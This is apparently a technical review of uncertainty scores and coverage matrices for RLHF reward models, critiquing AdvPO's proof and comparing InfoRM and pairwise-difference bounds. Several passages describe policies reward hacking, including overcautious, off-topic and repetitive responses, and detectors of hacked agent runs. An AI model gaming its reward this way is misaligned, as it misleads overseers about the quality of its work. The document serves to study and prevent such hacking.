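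The way Zhang and colleagues chose the final models is also a confound. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which can favor an overoptimized policy because that reward comes from the learned reward model. For AdvPO, they took a checkpoint with high reward and no continuous increase in uncertainty. Some of AdvPO's lead may therefore come from using the uncertainty score to decide when to stop training. That would still support the score, but it would weaken the evidence for the adversarial objective.

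### Where the proof fails

The part of the proof that places θ̂ near θ* depends on a function G. For each pair, let p_c(θ) be the probability that weights θ give to the chosen response, and p_r(θ) = 1 − p_c(θ) the probability for the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues define

G(θ) = Σ {[p_c(θ) − p_c(θ*)]e_c + [p_r(θ) − p_r(θ*)]e_r},

and claim that

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀA_s(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ (1/κ²)·G(θ̂)ᵀA_s⁻¹G(θ̂),

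where κ is a lower bound on the slope of the function that turns rewards into probabilities. Because the two probabilities sum to one, the bracket in front of e_r is minus the bracket in front of e_c. With d = e_c − e_r, the function simplifies to

G(θ) = Σ [σ(θ·d) − σ(θ*·d)]d.

The single embeddings have dropped out, and only difference vectors remain.

Let v be an undetermined direction of length 1, so that v·d = 0 for every training pair, and replace θ̂ by θ̂ + tv. Every θ̂·d stays the same, so G does not change and the new weights fit the labels exactly as well as the old ones. The left side of the claimed inequality grows without limit as t increases, so the inequality is false for large enough t. If θ̂ = θ* + tv, the right side is zero and the left side is t²·vᵀA_s v, which is at least λt², so the inequality fails for every nonzero t.

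The error comes from adapting a proof about a different kind of data. Zhang and colleagues follow a 2017 result on generalized linear bandits, where each observation has one feature vector a and its expected value depends on θ·a. A change in θ then changes the expected value by a slope times a·(θ − θ*), and summing over observations produces the matrix Σ aaᵀ. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability depends on θ·d. The same argument gives

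G(θ) = Σ s·d dᵀ(θ − θ*),

with s a slope of the logistic function for each pair. The matrix that comes out is Σ d dᵀ. If the difference vectors span the embedding space, the inequality holds with this matrix in place of A_s. The confidence region built from single responses does not follow from comparison labels alone.

One could try to make the bound hold by choosing a larger b. Suppose that λ = 1, every pair in the dataset has the embeddings (1,1) and (1,0), and the second weight is right but the first is wrong by 1. No comparison can correct the first weight, because the two responses in every pair have the same first coordinate.

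| Number of pairs | Smallest b that allows the error | Score of (1,0) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.2 | 0.099 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 0.010 | 1.4 |

As the dataset grows, the score shrinks but the required b grows at the same rate, so a valid bound never improves. Zhang and colleagues did not compute b but tuned b² over 1, 5, 10 and 15, so b was at most 3.9. With 10,000 pairs in this example, the search for the worst plausible weights could then move the first weight by at most 0.04, although its actual error is 1.

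The failure is exact only when the labels leave the weight along v completely undetermined. If the training pairs differ slightly along v, the labels do limit that weight, but the region built from A_s can still be far too narrow because A_s also counts the pairs' midpoints.

### Weights that training leaves alone

One defense of the single-response score is that training would never reach the weights in the counterexample. With the embedding frozen, plain gradient descent does not change the head's component along v, so the fitted weights cannot reach θ̂ + tv for a large t. If the head starts at zero, its component along v stays zero, and a policy gains no reward by changing its responses in that direction. Low uncertainty along v would then do little to encourage overoptimization.

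That is a good answer to the worry about exploitation, but it does not restore the bound. If the head starts at zero, its error along v equals the full true weight, θ*·v. This error stays the same however many pairs the dataset contains, while the single-response score keeps shrinking. Treating the error as small means assuming that people hardly care about anything that never varied within a training pair. The answer also requires a frozen embedding, but Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models from LLaMA-7B. When the embedding changes during training, a feature that never varied within a pair can start to affect directions where the head has weight.

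### Detectors and confidence bounds

Many uses need only a detector, a score that is higher for bad responses than for good ones often enough to be useful. Experiments can establish that without a theorem. A confidence bound is a stronger claim, because it guarantees that the error of a reward rarely exceeds a stated size. AdvPO's developers already use the score more like a detector when they tune b, but they have to find the right penalty strength by trial and error. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned penalty may be compensating for errors in the scale of the uncertainty. They warn that calibration becomes essential if theory fixes the penalty instead.

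Counting midpoints makes more sense for detecting unfamiliar responses. The embedding is learned, so it may be close to arbitrary for text unlike anything in the preference data. A garbled summary from an overoptimized policy is unfamiliar as a whole, which is a reason to distrust its reward even if the head's weights are right. But counting midpoints can miss a response that looks familiar and gets too high a reward. This could happen when a response adds citations, if that number of citations is common in the dataset but the two responses in each pair always have the same number.

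InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, offers the most extensive test of a detector of this kind. Its reward model compresses each prompt and response into a latent vector s, and training penalizes information in s that does not help to predict preferences. InfoRM then computes the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the latent vectors of responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. The formula looks much like AdvPO's score, but Σ is an average and A_s is a sum. Duplicating every response in the data would leave D unchanged, while it would divide AdvPO's score by about √2. D measures how unusual a response is for the starting policy, and it contains no information about how many comparisons support the reward.

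InfoRM subtracts a multiple of D from the reward of each response and also uses D to flag suspicious responses. If the latent vectors are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each response. InfoRM flags responses with p-values below 0.01. These p-values are only nominal because InfoRM first discards unusual responses from the starting policy to bring the distribution closer to a Gaussian.

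GPT-4 labeled some responses as reward hacking, such as overcautious, off-topic or repetitive ones. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, these responses had much larger distances than normal responses from the same policies. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the two groups. Adding the penalty to InfoRM improved the margin of wins over losses by 15 to 26 points on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts and by 3 to 12 points on its helpfulness prompts, depending on the language model.

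The same work also contains evidence against the general premise. In the latent space of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, and InfoRM concludes that its penalty and detector apply only in its own latent space. AdvPO, however, relies on standard reward models. The findings of both papers can be true, since the average score may follow a policy's drift even if individual outliers are often harmless. But InfoRM's evidence about the standard model is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which preserves local neighborhoods better than overall distances, so it is weaker than a comparison of the scores themselves would be.

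A derivation in the InfoRM paper may help explain the difference. To connect D with pessimism, the paper argues that Σ d dᵀ is roughly twice the sum of ssᵀ over single responses if latent vectors average zero and the two responses in a pair are independent draws. But the two responses share a prompt, so they are not independent. If each latent vector is an average for its prompt plus a deviation, the prompt average cancels in d. The matrix from differences then captures only variation within prompts, while the matrix from single responses also includes variation between prompts. The two matrices agree, up to the factor of two, only if the prompt averages hardly vary.

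InfoRM's training could make that nearly true. Information that is the same for both responses cannot help predict which one people prefer, and the training objective penalizes keeping it in the latent vector. A standard reward model's objective has no such penalty. If this explanation is right, the single response is a good unit for measuring coverage when the representation has already removed most of the information that the two responses share. Measuring the variation between prompts in both kinds of model would test this conjecture.

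In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), similarity to the training data failed to track uncertainty. The paper studies policies trained by direct preference optimization with different values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. As β rose, the policies' responses moved closer in cosine distance to the average embedding of UltraFeedback, the reward model's training set, yet disagreement within an ensemble of reward models also rose. The rank correlations with β were −1.00 and +1.00, but they were calculated across settings of β rather than individual responses. Cosine distance to a single average also ignores how much the data vary in each direction, so the result counts more heavily against that measure than against A_s.

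A detector can identify reward hacking without measuring coverage. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trained a small encoder on records of AI agents' actions from a benchmark called Terminal-Wrench, so that distances between embeddings reflect differences in reward and other recorded signals. A linear classifier trained on these embeddings separated hacked from honest runs with an AUC of 0.947, meaning that a randomly chosen hacked run scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one about 95% of the time. With a threshold that falsely flags 5% of honest runs, it caught 83% of the hacked ones. A language model used as a judge caught 71%, at roughly 10,000 times the cost per run. Unlike AdvPO's correlations, these figures directly measure how well a score sorts individual cases, but they don't measure how large the error in a reward is. The classifier also needs labeled examples of hacking,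 whereas a coverage score needs none and so has an advantage when a policy cheats in a way that nobody has labeled yet.

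## The case for encoding prompt and response together

AdvPO and InfoRM score vectors that a network computes from the prompt and the response together. The prompt matters because the same text can be a good response to one prompt and a bad response to another. A simpler measure that only compared the text of the response with responses in the preference data would give both cases the same score.

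*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) includes one prompt asking how to cook fried rice and another asking how to steal a neighbor's wifi. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is a good response to the wifi prompt but useless for the rice prompt. An encoder that reads only the response produces the same vector for both refusals, so they get the same reward and the same uncertainty. If the data contain thousands of refusals of harmful requests, a refusal to share a recipe will also appear well represented in the data.

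### Three parts of an embedding

By averaging over all combinations of prompts and responses, one can write any joint embedding as

e(x,y) = m + p(x) + q(y) + s(x,y).

Here m is the overall average, p(x) is the prompt part (how far the average embedding for prompt x lies from m), and q(y) is the corresponding response part. The remainder s(x,y) is the interaction, which depends on the particular combination, such as a refusal in reply to a harmless request. Subtracting two responses to the same prompt gives

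d = q(y_c) − q(y_r) + s(x,y_c) − s(x,y_r).

The overall average and the prompt part cancel, while the response part and the interaction remain.

A linear head can prefer different responses for different prompts only if the encoding has an interaction part. Without one, the reward gap between two responses would be the same for every prompt, so refusing would have to score higher than complying for both the rice and the wifi prompt, or for neither. Concatenating separate encodings of the prompt and the response doesn't add an interaction part.

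In a toy example, each part gets one coordinate, and a recipe and wifi-stealing instructions count as the same response, namely complying.

| Prompt and response | Prompt part | Response part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, comply | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| Rice, refuse | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| Wifi, comply | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Wifi, refuse | −10 | 1 | 1 |

If people prefer the recipe and the wifi refusal, the difference vectors are (0,−2,2) and (0,2,2). The rice comparison alone could mean that people dislike refusals or that they like responses that suit the prompt. Fitting both comparisons puts the weight on the interaction. The weight on the prompt coordinate stays undetermined because that coordinate is zero in both vectors.

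*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) points out that when the embedding is fixed, how much a training step changes the reward of an unseen response depends on that response only through its embedding. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the change is proportional to d·e(x,y). A step on the rice pair therefore leaves the rewards of both wifi responses unchanged. With a response-only encoder, the same step would lower the reward of every refusal.

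Real embeddings don't separate this neatly. Nearly all sensible responses to the rice prompt mention rice, so the topic also appears in q(y), and much of it cancels there too. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to predict a prompt's embedding from a response, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. In 87.7% of cases, the decoder's error was lower for a response that people had chosen than for a stylistic rewrite of it, but the error distinguished chosen from rejected responses no better than chance. So how well a prompt can be predicted from a response seems to have little to do with which of two responses people prefer. Correct refusals can even look off-topic by this measure, and Lu and colleagues leave it out of reward-model training when the chosen response looks much further off-topic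 than the rejected one.

### How a familiar prompt hides an unusual response

The prompt part cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, but it can account for most of the distance between responses to different prompts. In the toy example, the squared distance between complying and refusing on the rice prompt is 8. The squared distance between the two refusals, which answer different prompts, is 404, of which 400 comes from the prompt part.

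Suppose the policy writes a garbled response to the rice prompt, and the embedding is (10,5,0). This is 4.1 from the nearest of the four embeddings. An ordinary, helpful response to a new prompt about knitting, with embedding (0,−1,1), is 10 away. A detector based on this distance would flag the knitting response first.

That is the wrong priority for reinforcement learning, where the prompts often come from a fixed set while the policy's responses change. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls the change in responses response shift, as opposed to prompt shift. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of the two shifts on a reward model for English summaries by translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

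| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Performance fell by 6.6 percentage points with unfamiliar responses but by only 2.0 with unfamiliar prompts. This result comes from one reward model on one task, and translation is an unusual kind of shift, but a distance that depends mostly on the prompt would have mostly detected the less harmful change.

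A coverage matrix reduces the problem, because a displacement of 10 adds little to the score along a direction in which prompts vary widely. The problem remains when prompts and responses vary along the same direction, as with the citation counts that varied across the dataset but never within a pair. Suppose 50 of 100 training pairs answer programming prompts, with ten lines of code in every response, and the other 50 answer cooking prompts with no code. With λ = 1, the single-response matrix has an entry of 10,001 for the code coordinate. If the policy answers the rice prompt with ten lines of code, that coordinate adds only 0.1 to the uncertainty.

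A joint embedding can still flag this response if it has an interaction coordinate for code in reply to a cooking prompt. No training response has a nonzero value there, so a value of 1 would raise the score from 0.1 to about 1.0. An encoder given only the response has no such coordinate. This is the best reason to encode the two together, but it applies only if the network has learned the interaction.

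Preference training doesn't force a reward model to use the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that different training records usually contain different response pairs, so a model can reduce its loss while ignoring the prompts. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that does well on common benchmarks, by replacing the prompts in two of its training datasets with random others. The reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centered near their original values. Some of this insensitivity is legitimate, since a coherent answer is better than a garbled one for almost any prompt. But if a model whose gaps hardly depend on the prompt had learned to prefer refusals from prompts about wifi, it would also prefer a refusal over a recipe when the prompt asks for a recipe.

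Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two responses into a prompt-free gap and a prompt-related remainder. The prompt-free gap is the number g for which σ(gap − g) averages 1/2 over the prompts that could go with the two responses. If a pair has gaps of 1, 2 and 3 under three equally likely prompts, g is 2, and the remainders are −1, 0 and 1. Their method postpones training on pairs with large prompt-free gaps, which pushes the model to use the prompt.

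### Comparisons between responses to different prompts

The prompt part stays undetermined only because both responses in a pair share a prompt. If a judge compares the rice recipe with the wifi refusal, which answer different prompts, the difference vector is (20,−2,0). With λ = 1, adding this comparison to the two earlier ones lowers the uncertainty of the prompt coordinate from 1 to 0.06.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that theory gives no reason to avoid comparing responses to different prompts. A preference dataset typically has N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating a separate reward for each response from random pairs takes on the order of N log N comparisons, so reward models have to rely on features that responses share. A regression on embeddings can use the difference vector between any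 two responses. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues, which depend on the data through difference vectors, don't require a shared prompt either.

Their theorem assumes a known embedding, a true reward that is a smooth function of it, and a sparse neural network trained close to the best possible loss. The error in the predicted preference probabilities then shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, at least as fast as

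n^(−(1+a)k / ((1+a)k + D)),

where n is the number of comparisons, k is the smoothness of the reward, D is the length of the embedding, and a is larger when near-certain outcomes are rarer. This establishes convergence, but the rate is very slow. With D = 100, k = 2 and a = 1, the exponent is −1/26, so halving the bound takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as much data.

Sun and colleagues' theorem bounds the average error over the kind of pairs in the training data. If those pairs always share a prompt, the estimated rewards can still be off by a different constant for each prompt. Their conclusion that the estimated reward converges to the true one up to a single additive constant is therefore too strong for such data.

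The longer version, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), adds that comparing responses to different prompts can improve label quality. Judges make more mistakes when two responses are close in reward, and responses to different prompts tend to be further apart. If reward gaps are Gaussian and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, judges pick the better response 67.5% of the time when the gap has a variance of 1, 72.5% when it is 2, and 77.8% when it is 4. (The paper lists these figures by the variance of a single response's reward, but they match the variance of the gap.) If average rewards differ between prompts as much as rewards differ within a prompt, comparing across prompts doubles the variance and raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%.

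This argument has two problems. The gain in that example comes entirely from differences between prompt averages, which don't help to choose among responses to one prompt. And correct labels aren't always informative, because a label that is easy to predict adds little to the curvature of the loss. By the theorem's corollary, it is better to compare responses that are close in reward, since the bound on the error in a gap contains 1/(p(1 − p)). The choice of pairs therefore has to balance getting correct labels against getting informative ones.

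### The experiments on cross-prompt labels

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B, each with and without additional fine-tuning. They used the helpful and harmless prompts from Anthropic's data, with about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts for each. In each run, a gold reward model supplied 40,000 noisy labels comparing either two responses to the same prompt or two randomly chosen prompt–response pairs. The reward models trained on these labels were small networks or decision trees that took fixed Gemma 2B embeddings as input. Sun and colleagues used the learned reward to select the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, then scored the selected response with the gold model. They repeated each run with five random seeds and varied the label noise, dataset size and training method, for a total of over 12,000 runs.

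Sun and colleagues report that labels comparing responses to different prompts gave substantially better reward models than labels comparing responses to the same prompt. To find out why, they had the gold model rank ten responses to each prompt. When they built the same-prompt pairs from the two middle-ranked responses, the reward models often failed to improve on the language model's ordinary output, and switching to cross-prompt pairs helped greatly. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt pairs had a smaller advantage. Randomly drawn pairs had reward gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may also lack contrast.

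The test involves choosing among responses to a single prompt, so the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels. The test therefore can't show whether cross-prompt labels lead to correct estimates of that part. The gains must come from better estimates of how responses and prompt–response interactions affect the reward, presumably because responses to different prompts differ in more ways than two responses to the same prompt. When Shen and colleagues compared methods for choosing which pairs to label, cross-prompt labels helped most with the method that picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is most uncertain.

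A gold model scores all responses on one scale, so it can compare any two. But if its developers trained it on same-prompt comparisons, as is usual, the overall level of its scores for each prompt is partly arbitrary too. It therefore matters more whether people can compare responses to different prompts. Bansal and colleagues collected 2,000 human comparisons, within and across prompts, on Reddit summaries and helpfulness dialogues. Annotators expressed a preference in 71% of cross-prompt comparisons and called the rest ties. In one comparison, one response suggested that a scratching dog without fleas might have dry skin, and the other declined to provide a chili recipe. Each had lost to another response to its own prompt, but the annotator judged that the dog response answered its prompt better.

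| Dataset | Human agreement, same prompt | Human agreement, different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Helpfulness dialogues | 70.1% | 68.8% |

People can compare responses to different prompts, though they agree somewhat less on summaries. Bansal and colleagues expect problems when the prompts are very different, such as the rice and wifi prompts, because annotators may simply favor helpful responses over harmful ones or the reverse. They suggest pairing similar prompts, which would make the labels easier to interpret but would connect the reward levels of very different prompts only through chains of intermediate prompts.

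### When the prompt part matters

The prompt's contribution to the reward doesn't affect a choice among responses to one prompt, but it matters for ranking or filtering examples across prompts, as in the *Poolwise* experiments. It would also matter if a developer sent every response with a reward below some threshold to a human reviewer. Uncertainty about this contribution can change such decisions, so it belongs in the uncertainty score.

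The prompt's contribution to uncertainty should cancel when comparing responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't in the usual score. That score is the square root of the sum of squared contributions from separate directions. Suppose the prompt part contributes 10 to the uncertainty of each of two responses, and the other parts contribute 1 to one response and 3 to the other. The scores are √101 ≈ 10.05 and √109 ≈ 10.44. The penalties then differ by 0.39, whereas without the prompt part they would differ by 2. Uncertainty about the prompt level therefore weakens the distinction between responses that pessimism depends on.

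### Models that read both responses at once

Some preference models take the prompt and both responses as a single input and predict which response is better. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses both this format and the ordinary one, in which the model evaluates one response alone. A network that receives both responses can compare them point by point, for instance by finding where two calculations diverge.

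Sun and colleagues note that a network trained on two joined embeddings can't score one response independently of the other, and that its preference may not reverse when the two responses swap places. Ranking is also slower because, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out, the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of responses. A reward model needs 16 evaluations to rank 16 responses, while a pairwise model needs 120 even if it reads each pair in only one order.

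A pairwise model can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, cycles can arise systematically when people judge different pairs mainly on different aspects of the items. A model that assigns each response a single reward cannot reproduce a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a compromise that gives each response a vector and computes the preference from the two vectors. This method can express cycles while evaluating each response only once.

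PPO still needs one number per response. A developer can get one from a pairwise model by averaging a response's probability of winning against a set of reference responses, but the result depends on the set. Suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A, and each response has a 0.5 probability of winning against itself. If the set is 80% B and 20% C, the average winning probabilities of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. If it is 20% B and 80% C, they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and A falls from first place to last.

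## The case for measuring coverage over differences between responses

A news site that runs LinUCB learns from clicks on single articles. Suppose the site instead showed two articles side by side and recorded only which one the visitor opened. If payoffs are linear in the features, the probability of opening the first article depends on θ·(a − b), where a and b are the two feature vectors, so every observation concerns a difference. This is called a dueling bandit problem, and the case for difference vectors comes from its confidence regions.

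Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, trace the problem to a 2009 paper by Yue and Joachims. Dudík and colleagues added contexts, which correspond to prompts, in 2015. In 2021 Saha proved near-optimal guarantees for contextual duels, and Pacchiano, Saha and Lee studied comparisons between whole sequences of actions. A language model's response is such a sequence, with one action per token. Zhu and colleagues obtained a similar confidence region but used it to study how good a policy can be learned from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas a dueling-bandit algorithm chooses which options to compare next.

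### A confidence region built from differences

Let M be the average of ddᵀ over the n difference vectors in the dataset, plus λI. Multiplying M by n gives the coverage matrix built from differences, with nλ in place of λ. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error in the estimated weights. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(ΔᵀMΔ) ≤ C·√((D + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

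| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | A universal constant, whose value the lemma leaves open |
| D | The length of the embedding, which is the number of weights to estimate |
| δ | The accepted probability that the bound fails |
| n | The number of comparisons |
| B | An upper limit on the length of the weight vector θ |
| L | An upper limit on the length of any embedding, which enters through γ |
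| γ | The smallest slope of the logistic function over all possible reward gaps |
| λ | The regularization, which keeps M invertible |

Two embeddings of length L can differ by a vector of length up to 2L, so the largest possible gap is 2LB and γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents, but its proof uses 2LB. The constant γ is the factor p(1 − p) for the most lopsided pair the limits allow. If no gap can exceed 3, γ is 0.045.

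The proof shows why differences appear. The curvature of the average loss is at least γ times M without its λI term, and the fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true ones. Together these facts give

γ·Δᵀ(M − λI)Δ ≤ −g·Δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss at the true weights. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the right side is at most √(gᵀM⁻¹g)·√(ΔᵀMΔ). Each pair contributes to g its difference vector times the discrepancy between its label and the label's true probability. These discrepancies average zero and never exceed 1 in size, so gᵀM⁻¹g is of order (D + log(1/δ))/n. Solving the inequality for ΔᵀMΔ gives the lemma. Single embeddings never enter, because neither the gradient nor the curvature contains them.

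The lemma also gives a sensible bound along an undetermined direction v. M contributes only λ in that direction, so the bound on the error v·Δ never drops below CB, however large n becomes. This is correct, because the comparisons add nothing along v to the assumption that θ has length at most B.

Zhu and colleagues extend the matrix to rankings, which labelers produced for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the matrix averages over all of them. For one prompt, the sum of ddᵀ over these pairs equals

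K·Σ (e_j − ē)(e_j − ē)ᵀ,

where ē is the average embedding of the K responses. So with complete rankings, the difference matrix is a single-response matrix after subtracting each prompt's average. The two constructions disagree only about variation between prompts.

### From the region to a policy

For each policy, let g now stand for the average embedding of its responses minus a fixed reference vector. Pessimistic maximum likelihood, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, picks the policy with the highest value of

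g·θ̂ − f·√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where f is the right side of the lemma. AdvPO has the same kind of objective, with a KL penalty added and the single-response matrix in place of M.

By Theorem 3.2, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times f·√(g*ᵀM⁻¹g*), where g* is computed for the best policy. The bound does not depend on the coverage of other policies. If the true weights lie inside the region, each policy's pessimistic value is no higher than its true value, so the algorithm cannot choose a poorly covered policy merely because its reward is overestimated. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so if the comparisons cover only a mediocre policy well, the algorithm still does about as well as that policy or better.

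### How maximum likelihood fails on four responses

The four-action problem from the start of the report shows what pessimism prevents. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

With n = 1,001, response 2 has a 27% chance of beating response 3 in their only comparison, even though it is one point worse. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on θ allows. The table gives the estimated rewards in that case, assuming the 1,000 other labels yield the correct second weight. It also gives the uncertainty scores of the four embeddings, with λ = 1 in each coverage matrix.

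| Response | Embedding | True reward | Estimated reward | Score, matrix from differences | Score, matrix from single responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1,0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 0.032 |
| 2 | (1,0,0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 0.71 | 0.032 |
| 3 | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0,1,0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.045 |

Taking the highest estimate means choosing response 1 and losing 1 point relative to response 4. This happens with a probability of 27%, so the expected loss is 0.27, above the 0.1 in Theorem 3.9. Adding comparisons between responses 1 and 2 doesn't help, since the first weight still depends on a single label. Zhu and colleagues state the theorem for every n above 1 but write out the proof for n above 500. They need the larger n to control the second weight, but that weight hardly matters, because whenever the first weight is positive, response 1 scores above response 4 and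 response 2 above response 3.

Subtracting k times the uncertainty score, with the difference matrix and k = 2.5, lowers response 1 to −0.31 and leaves response 4 at 0.02, the highest of the four. With the single-response matrix, no value of k puts response 4 ahead of response 1, because response 4 has the higher uncertainty score and a stronger penalty only widens response 1's lead. The dataset contains responses 1 and 2 about a thousand times each, which is why the single-response matrix gives them low uncertainty scores. The difference matrix's success depends on measuring from response 3, because response 4 would look poorly covered if measured from response 2.

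Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that a similar failure can occur with less lopsided data. Their example has three responses, bounded rewards and a dataset that covers the best response well. A single unlucky label for a poor response still misleads direct preference optimization and several of its variants. With a probability of at least 9.8%, the resulting policy loses more than 0.15, whatever the number of comparisons. Direct preference optimization penalizes divergence from the starting policy, but this doesn't prevent the failure because the penalty doesn't depend on how often judges compared a response.

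### Which lower bounds favor differences

Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues shows that their rate is the best possible up to constants. Every algorithm loses at least a constant times Λ√(D/n) on some problem where the best policy's coverage factor √(g*ᵀM⁻¹g*) is at most Λ. This matches the upper bound in Λ, D and n. The proof uses D/3 prompts with three responses each. Nearly all comparisons are between the second and third responses, and only a fraction 2/Λ² are between the first and third. The first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and it is hard to tell which because so few comparisons include the first.

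But the third response in this construction has an embedding of zero, so subtracting it changes nothing and the difference vectors are themselves single embeddings. The theorem establishes the rate but gives no reason to prefer measuring coverage over differences.

Chen and Tan call a problem inconsistent if two candidate responses to some prompt have a difference vector outside the span of the compared differences. They prove that for every inconsistent problem, there is a second problem with the same data but different true weights, such that no algorithm's loss goes to zero on both. If the best response differs from another candidate along an undetermined direction v, moving the true weights far enough along v makes the other candidate better without changing the probability of any label. The result doesn't depend on how often each response occurs, so it would hold even if a dataset contained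 both responses a million times.

When a problem is consistent, Chen and Tan can say how quickly mistakes disappear. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, estimates a reward gap by writing the difference vector as a weighted sum of compared differences, then combining the observed log-odds with the same weights. Many weightings may work. RL-LOW takes the one that minimizes Σ w²/N, where N is the share of the comparisons spent on each pair. A short calculation shows that this minimum equals

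dᵀV⁻¹d,

where V is the average outer product of the compared differences. It is the squared uncertainty score with differences in both places, apart from λ and the scale.

Dividing this quantity by the squared reward gap measures how hard it is to tell an inferior response from the best one. If H is the largest such ratio, the expected loss of RL-LOW after n comparisons eventually falls at least as fast as exp(−n/(C′H)) for a constant C′. Chen and Tan prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on H across all consistent problems. Suppose an inferior response is 1 point worse than the best one and differs from it by 1 along a single coordinate. If half the comparisons involve a difference of 1 along that coordinate, H is 2. If only 1% do, H is 100, and reaching the same exponent takes 50 times as many comparisons. These upper and lower bounds are the strongest theoretical support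 for the difference score, which appears in both. They hold for a finite set of candidate responses, a known embedding and bounded rewards.

### Coverage for nonlinear rewards

A coverage matrix requires a linear reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) remove that restriction in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every candidate reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. It then seeks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a baseline distribution of responses. They include the baseline because the remaining candidates constrain the difference in reward between two responses but not the reward of a single response.

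For a candidate r, let h = r* − r be its error. The coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates, of

(average of h under the target policy − average of h under the baseline) / √(average of (h(y) − h(y′))² over training pairs),

or zero if no candidate gives a positive value. The numerator is the error in the target policy's advantage, and the denominator is the typical error in reward gaps on the data.

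Suppose one candidate undervalues each citation by 0.5 points and is otherwise correct. If the responses in each training pair differ by one citation and the target policy adds three citations relative to the baseline, the ratio is 1.5/0.5 = 3. If the responses in every pair have the same number of citations, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is infinite.

Zhan and colleagues prove that FREEHAND falls short of the target policy by at most a constant times

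Cov·κ·√(log(N/δ)/n),

where Cov is the coefficient, κ is the inverse of the smallest slope, and N is the effective number of candidate reward functions. For a linear reward, log N is roughly D and the coefficient is at most √(gᵀV⁻¹g), with g the target's average embedding minus the baseline's. The result then matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. If the target policy is the baseline itself, the coefficient is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is no worse than the baseline. The price of this generality is computation. The search over policies and candidate rewards is hard in general, and a practical version has to replace the strict limit on fit with a penalty.

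The same paper also gives an argument for measuring coverage over single responses. If the baseline is the distribution of the second responses in the training pairs, the coefficient is at most √C_tr. C_tr is calculated one response at a time, as the largest ratio between the target policy's probability of a response and that response's probability among the first responses in the pairs. If the target policy is never more than four times as likely to produce a response as the distribution of first responses, the coefficient is at most 2, whatever the class of reward functions.

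This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Chen and Tan, because the derivation assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. If responses vary in their number of citations and are paired at random, many pairs will differ in that number. If the pairs are instead matched on number of citations, the assumption fails, and a dataset can cover every response without testing the weight on citations. The two responses in an ordinary preference pair share a prompt, so they can be independent draws only for a given prompt, and the ratio has to hold within each prompt too. A response that is common only as an answer to other prompts doesn't count.

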